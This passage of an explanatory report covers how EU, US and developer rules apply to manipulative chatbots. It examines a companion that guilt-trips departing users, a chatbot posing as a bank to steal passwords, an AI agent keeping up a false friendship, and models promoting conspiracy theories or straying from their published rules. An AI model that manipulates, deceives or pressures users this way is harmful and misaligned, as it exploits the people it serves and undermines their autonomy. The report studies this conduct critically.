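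The more direct remedy is to restrict the chatbot. It could accept a user's first refusal and raise the subject again only if something relevant had changed. This would protect people who have already decided, even if they don't notice the pressure. Operators who benefit from repeated requests are unlikely to adopt this limit voluntarily, so it falls to regulators and the companies that build the models.

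### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's 2024 AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) bans those that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

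The Act prohibits a system only if it meets all the conditions, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator. The table applies the first ban to a companion chatbot that makes a user feel guilty for leaving and to a chatbot that poses as a bank to get a customer's password.

| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | Companion that guilt-trips a user | Chatbot that poses as a bank |
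|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably, if the company designed the plea to keep her there | Yes |
| Aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour | Arguable, since she stays a little longer | Yes |
| Appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful if she sees what the plea is for | Yes, because she doesn't know who is asking |
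| A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Yes, if she would have left | Yes |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Not from one conversation | Yes, because she could lose her savings |

The companion falls outside the prohibition mainly because of the last condition. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the plea kept people less than half a minute longer than a neutral goodbye did. But according to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, harm can build up over time. A companion that made a user lose sleep every night for months might therefore meet that condition.

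The second ban might apply if the user were a lonely 13-year-old and the app exploited her age. It doesn't require a manipulative technique or an impaired ability to make an informed decision, but it still requires a material distortion of her behaviour and significant harm that is actual or reasonably likely. An app may therefore occasionally plead with a child without breaking this law.

The bank impostor meets every condition of the first ban, even if the bank blocks the payment in time, because harm only has to be reasonably likely. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans give a similar example of a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to defraud someone. The guidelines are not binding, according to LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act*, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act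 means. The ban adds little against a criminal gang, which is already breaking fraud law, but it would be more useful against a company that sold a chatbot built for such scams.

Nadia's employer would be in more trouble over the invented consent form than over the six requests. The false form hid a fact she needed to make an informed decision, whereas the requests only tired her. A lawyer could argue that exhaustion also impairs an informed decision, but the rule's wording fits deception better than pressure. In either case, the person harmed may be someone else, so it would count if Owen lost his job.

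The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, has applied since 27 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). It added prohibitions that took effect on 2 December. These respond to AI-generated sexualised images, as Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* explains, so they don't extend the ban on manipulation to milder forms.

### Labels and risks to whole populations

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has also required providers to ensure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial, run the week before, suggests that this duty will do little to make an openly artificial chatbot less persuasive. The duty could matter more when a chatbot poses as a human, as the AI agent in Gressel and colleagues' experiment did during a week-long false friendship.

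Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the EU borrow from its rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they chose the audience. A chatbot would similarly have to disclose its operator's aims and the instructions it was given to achieve them. Operators are unlikely to volunteer this, since participants who saw the instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported heavier penalties for it. An operator could also lie about its aims, so the researchers want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

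Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning risks on a very large scale. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

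The code would apply to a model that could help someone mislead millions of voters over many conversations. A single stolen password or a companion pleading with one user falls well below that scale. The code would more plausibly cover the same plea made to 20 million users, but someone would have to show that the pleading was a strategy and not just a fault repeated across conversations.

### American laws on companion chatbots

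American states have regulated companion chatbots more directly. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to tell users at the start that they aren't talking to a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours in a long conversation. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar requirement on suicidal thoughts. Operators must also identify the chatbot as artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break. People who are injured because an operator breaks the law can sue the operator.

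As passed, neither law forbids a companion chatbot from pleading with an adult who says goodbye. Repeated notices that the chatbot isn't human might make users feel less as if they are abandoning someone, but most users already know it isn't human. California's reminder to take a break at least supports a young user's wish to leave, but a teenager who meant to log off at ten could still be chatting at half past twelve without having seen one.

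The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not they involve AI. It could use that power against a company whose chatbot lies to make a sale. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots, protect children and make money from users' engagement. It was seeking information and had not found that any of them had broken the law. The lawsuits over deaths may set further limits.

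### What developers forbid

A developer's own rules can cover conversations that are too minor for any regulator to address. Some of these rules set how powerful a model may become before it needs extra safeguards, and others set how it should treat its users.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets thresholds at which a model's abilities call for extra precautions. The manipulation threshold covers models that could be misused to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. A model that could persuade much of an electorate not to vote might cross it. A companion chatbot that pressures users not to leave would not, nor would a model that tricked a few people into giving up their passwords.

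In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It left the subject to its usage policies and its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Under that version of the framework, a model's persuasive ability could not by itself delay a release.

In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) made a firm commitment not to allow the use of its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this and the other "red lines" unchanged in the new edition published on 29 October 2026. The new edition groups its guidance around a few basic values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around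 Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

A passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new edition comes close to the idea of considered judgement. It tells the model to consider how a user might see things on reflection. If she might come to regret an angry email, for example, the model may point this out, but it should not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This is the right kind of rule for the Claude users who regretted sending messages that the chatbot had drafted, and it also rules out manipulating people for their own good.

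A companion that guilt-trips a departing user would seem to violate the value of human agency, unless the user had asked for a clingy character. The bank impostor would violate the rules on harm and honesty. The rules are less clear about an operator's hidden aim. By default, the model should approach questions objectively and should not tell people what they seem to want to hear, but developers can explicitly tell it to take a side. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI promised users transparency about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, but only in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encouraged other developers to do the same but didn't require it. A campaign's chatbot could therefore argue honestly for one side without showing voters its instructions.

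OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its rulebook, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models to measure how well they followed their developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 scored 79 per cent on average for following OpenAI's rules, but lower on avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84 per cent on Anthropic's rules. Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores mainly show that a model's behaviour can differ from its developer's published rules.

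Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) says the most about methods of influence. Claude may try to change someone's mind with evidence and arguments, and it may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users, but they can't direct it to manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency or threats.

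These principles forbid both the dishonest guilt trip and the request for the bank password. They are harder to apply to the agent in Anthropic's trial with professional analysts. The agent was instructed to argue honestly, but many of the analysts would surely have wanted to know that its side had been assigned by coin flip.

The rules did not stop Claude Opus 4.6 from promoting conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues asked it to. GPT-5.2 mostly refused, although OpenAI no longer tracked persuasion as a risk in its Preparedness Framework.
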